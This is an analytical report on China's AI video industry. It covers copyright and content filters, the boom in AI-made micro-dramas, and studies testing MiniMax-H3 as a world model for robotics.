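Some experts told the Financial Times that Chinese companies had been more aggressive in using copyrighted material. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Asia Society points to a 2025 report by the US Trade Representative that criticises widespread online piracy in China, which could make films easier and cheaper to collect. But this does not show what any particular model was trained on. The Hollywood studios' lawsuit against MiniMax may produce firmer evidence.

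The American companies OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI also let people generate copyrighted characters when they first released their image and video models, according to Asia Society. The studios are suing an American company, Midjourney, too. It is therefore conjecture that Chinese companies trained on more copyrighted material than American ones, and even more speculative that this made their models better.

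The evidence on content filters is better. Ben Chiang of Director AI told the Financial Times that American tools would "constantly run into errors", blocking requests without identifying the problem. Several other developers and creators told the newspaper that looser restrictions made Chinese models easier to use.

Looser filters can win customers, but they probably do little for the quality of the clips. A model whose filters block animating an actor's photograph can still make an excellent clip of a fox. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards in February, and Seedance 2.0 was still tied for first place in June. xAI puts few restrictions on Grok Imagine, but the company's best model still trailed the leaders in August.

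Whether Chinese filters are looser also depends on the subject. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* describes a system that blocks political dissent effectively but lets much else through. Clips made with Sora and Veo were popular on Chinese social media, partly because many Chinese models avoid anything subversive. Since September 2025, China has required visible labels at the beginning and end of AI-generated videos, but ChinaTalk found many clips without them.

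China has strict rules on AI video but enforces them unevenly. It may lack the legislation to stop people from making films with AI, as Ian Dixon, a film scholar in Singapore, told Ang, but it does regulate the results. In September 2026 it began requiring a label on every episode of an AI-made micro-drama, and regulators are pressing platforms to check that producers have permission to use people's faces and voices. A summary of Caixin Global's *China’s Tech Titans Tussle in AI Video Gold Rush* (2026) mentions a dispute involving the actress Dilraba Dilmurat and the removal of 37,000 clips.

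### Micro-dramas

China has more than 800 million micro-drama viewers, and the market passed 100 billion yuan in 2025, according to Economic Information Daily's *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成* (2026). AI has greatly increased the supply. *广电总局：前8个月上线微短剧中AI剧超九成* (Bai, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that producers released 430,000 micro-dramas in the first eight months of 2026, 13 times as many as in all of 2025. By the end of October the total was nearly 550,000, according to Caixin's *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (2026).

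| Period in 2026 | Micro-dramas released | Share made with AI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 128,000 | Over 95% | Caixin |
| April to June | 239,000 | 64% | Caixin |
| January to August | 430,000 | Over 90% | Bai |
| January to October | Nearly 550,000 | Over 94% | Caixin |

Some of these figures conflict. If AI made 94% of the 550,000 dramas, at most about 33,000 were made without it, but the second-quarter figures alone imply 86,000. The second-quarter figures come from an industry association and the ten-month total from the broadcasting regulator, and the two bodies may define an AI drama differently.

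The growth figures are also uncertain, because sources disagree about how many dramas came out in 2025. Bai's figures imply that producers released about 33,000 micro-dramas that year, but The New York Times' *How A.I. Is Transforming China's Entertainment Industry* cites a consulting firm's count of nearly 50,000 new AI dramas on Douyin in March 2026, and says that this nearly matched the platform's total for 2025. Either way, AI dramas went from a novelty to most of the industry's output in about a year.

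Low costs made this possible. Cai Yiming, chief scientist at the production company 中影年年, told 经济参考报 that an AI drama costs 30,000 to 50,000 yuan to make, compared with 300,000 to 500,000 for one filmed with actors. Ang cites a lower Caixin figure of under 20,000 yuan for a 100-minute drama at some large companies in Hangzhou. That is less than 200 yuan (about $29) a minute, close to the $30 a minute that The New York Times reports.

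At API prices, a minute of 720p video from Seedance 2.0 costs about 60 yuan, so a budget of 200 yuan a minute pays for three attempts at every shot and leaves 20 yuan for the script, the staff and everything else. In the Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, Shao Zhikun, who runs a 60-person AI drama team in Hangzhou, compares the work to playing the lottery. His team saves money by first making still images, which are cheaper, and using them to guide the video model. It produces about 100 dramas a month.

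Producers like Shao are valuable customers for companies that make video models. They need a lot of footage quickly, and their viewers tend to forgive visual flaws. If the average AI drama cost 20,000 yuan, producers spent more than 10 billion yuan on the dramas they released between January and October. Only part of that went to the makers of video models, but the total is large compared with Kling's revenue of 1.5 billion yuan for the first half of the year.

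The timing suggests that micro-dramas didn't put Chinese companies ahead in the first place. Almost none of China's micro-dramas were made with AI in early 2025, according to Ang, but Kuaishou had launched Kling in June 2024, and Chinese companies were already ahead of Runway and Luma by August 2025. The New York Times attributes the boom in AI micro-dramas partly to better tools, including Seedance 2.0, so the models helped create the demand. That demand now helps pay for the next models and may explain why so many Chinese companies can stay in the market.

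Demand also comes from foreign customers and other industries. Kling earns most of its revenue abroad, and the United States is a major market, according to Zeng Yushen, who runs its international business. Amazon's biblical series *House of David* used Kling among other AI tools, and AI helped create 73 of the first season's 850 visual-effects shots. Online shops also want AI video. One retailer asked the video company Firework for 100,000 product clips, Firework's chief executive told the Financial Times.

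Demand from micro-dramas may not stay this high. *AI Short Drama Boom Could End in Losses for 99% of Newcomers* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 267 of the 44,200 AI dramas added to Douyin in April passed 100 million views. Regulators had removed 68,000 micro-dramas by mid-September, and Economic Information Daily reports that more than 90% of the offending material came from AI dramas. Hao Cheng of the streaming service Mango TV told China Securities Journal (2026) that AI animation had made micro-dramas cheaper and faster to produce but had not greatly improved them.

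Demand better explains why Chinese firms moved ahead when it is considered alongside the priorities of American labs. Chinese companies had a growing number of paying customers for video just as OpenAI decided that its chips were more useful for other work. Google also stayed in video and had caught up by July.

### From video models to world models

In her Bloomberg column, Catherine Thorbecke argues that the main value of AI video lies outside entertainment. The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video* sets out her reasoning. Making a convincing clip requires a model to learn roughly how things move, how one event causes another and how objects behave. These abilities could be the beginnings of a world model, a system that predicts how a physical scene will change. *What are AI 'world models'* (Chang, 2026) adds that such systems increasingly have to predict the effect of an action before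 anyone takes it. A robot could then test several ways of lifting a glass in simulation and use the best one.

China already builds most of the world's humanoid robots, so better world models could give its manufacturers the software they need. Thorbecke warns that Washington is paying too little attention to this while it concentrates on chatbots.

Chen Jianyu, founder of the Chinese humanoid-robot company Robot Era, argues that learning from video could give robots a more intuitive grasp of the physical world than systems based mainly on language (Liu Caiyi, 2026, *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up*). Shengshu, the maker of Vidu, is working on both video generation and world models. Runway, an American company, already sells a simulator to robotics and self-driving firms.

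A plausible video can still be a wrong prediction. Suppose a robot pushes a mug towards the edge of a table. In one clip the mug stops just in time, and in another it falls and breaks. Viewers might find both convincing, but only one matches what would really happen. The outcome depends on the mug's weight, the friction of the table and the force of the push, which a picture may not reveal.

Even a fairly accurate model can mislead a robot that uses it to choose between actions. Suppose 10 out of 100 possible grips on an object would work, and the model classifies each grip correctly 90% of the time. It would label 9 of the 10 good grips as good, but also 9 of the 90 bad ones, so half of the grips it labeled good would fail.

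OpenAI's research on Sora found that larger models learned to keep scenes consistent in three dimensions but still got basic events wrong, such as glass shattering.

### Testing H3's physical reasoning

*Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?*, by researchers from the National University of Singapore, Fudan University and Tencent, tests this directly. Most video tests describe the desired result in the prompt, but the researchers left out a crucial part, which H3 had to infer from images, sounds or earlier footage.

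In one kind of task, H3 receives a picture of three cups made of different materials and an audio recording of one hitting the floor. It should make a video in which the cup that matches the sound falls. In another, a ball rolls into the road in front of a car, and H3 should continue the video with the car slowing down, because a child may be running after the ball.

Three experts judged each result independently and then compared their decisions. They accepted any video that met the requirement, since there could be several correct versions. A realistic video that got the event wrong counted as a failure.

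| Task | Requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Combine several views of a scene | 200 | 43.5% |
| Use a sound to interpret a picture | 146 | 27.4% |
| Continue a video appropriately | 100 | 56.0% |
| Combine a video with a sound or spoken instruction | 71 | 47.9% |
| All tasks | 517 | 42.0% |

H3 succeeded in 217 of the 517 cases. It did worst with sounds, although it accepts recordings as input. It succeeded in only 6 of 34 cases involving machinery noises. Some failures showed the wrong animal or appliance, and others showed the right objects but left out the action, such as someone typing or opening a can. When continuing videos, H3 made skateboards and rolling objects move in impossible ways, or failed to preserve changes that had already happened.

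H3 succeeded in all nine traffic cases. This result looks the best for self-driving cars, but it is also one of the least certain, because a model that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all nine about once in 13 attempts. H3 succeeded in only five of the ten cases specifically about physics.

The tasks with several views are the closest to robotics, and much of their material came from datasets of household jobs collected to train robots. In some examples, the researchers gave H3 the first and last frames from cameras on a robot's left and right wrists and asked for matching videos of the action in between. H3 therefore had images of how the job should end, which a robot planning its next move would not have. Its 43.5% success rate on the tasks with several views fits with Huxiu's much smaller trial, in which H3 and Seedance 2.5 both failed to make a usable robot-training video.

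The researchers tested only H3, so their results can't show whether Chinese models predict physical events better than American ones. A failure could mean that H3 predicted the wrong event, or that it predicted the right one but drew it badly. But either error could lead a robot relying on the video to take the wrong action.

### Turning H3 into an interactive world

A world model also needs to respond to actions. *H3-World* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts H3 to follow the kind of controls used in video games. The training used 7,872 gameplay clips, about 11 hours in total, and left the original model unchanged. The added weights amount to 0.199% of H3's parameters.

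Their method turns each combination of key presses into a short sentence, such as an instruction for a man to walk backward while the camera pans right. The software divides the clip into 37 short intervals and gives each its own instruction. It also restricts the transformer's comparisons so that an instruction directly affects only its own interval. Information can still pass between intervals, which keeps the movement smooth.

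In one test, the camera had to pan left and then switch to the right partway through. The researchers measured its sideways movement, using positive numbers for left and negative numbers for right:

| Version | First part (left) | Second part (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Original H3, one instruction for the whole clip | 0.0 | −17.3 |
| Original H3, one instruction per interval | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| H3-World | +52.7 | −106.0 |

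Only H3-World followed both instructions, but the original H3 responded just as strongly when the camera had to move in one direction throughout. H3 could already pan, and the extra training taught it when to do so. H3-World also followed a combination of movements absent from its training clips, and worked with scenes in very different visual styles.

This supports part of Thorbecke's argument, because a strong video model needed very little extra training to become controllable. However, the controls only move a character and a camera, so they do not test whether the model can predict what happens when a hand squeezes a paper cup.

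H3-World also generates a whole clip at once, so the user has to choose every action in advance. A robot could use such a model to compare plans before moving, but not to respond to a surprise halfway through. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not run in real time, make plans or keep a lasting record of the world. They also relied mainly on selected examples to show that it works in new situations.

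### American world models and Chinese robots

American companies are working on the same problem. Nvidia develops its Cosmos models for robots and self-driving vehicles, and the latest generation, Cosmos 3, has open weights. H3 did better than Cosmos 3 in blind votes, but that doesn't show which model better predicts whether a robot will drop a plate. Gwern.net's *‘video generation’ directory* also lists a 2026 world model for simulating driving from the self-driving company Waymo.

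A fair comparison would give Chinese and American models the same starting scenes and robot actions, then check their predictions against what the robots did. It would also measure whether robots complete more tasks with the models' help. Neither video rankings nor the two studies of H3 do this.

China's clearest advantage in robotics is hardware. The country controls much of the supply chain and makes an estimated 70% of the world's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, according to Time's *China Dominates the Physical AI Race*. Much of this strength came from making electric vehicles, so it does not depend on China's lead in AI video.

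H3's licence could also slow any transfer from video to robotics, because it bans using H3 to improve other AI models, which appears to rule out training a robot's software on H3 videos without MiniMax's permission. The technology is at an early stage in any case. Yicai's *World Models Are Still Far From Industrial Use* (2026) reported in November that Chinese entrepreneurs at a forum hosted by the video platform Bilibili said world models were still far from ready for industrial use.
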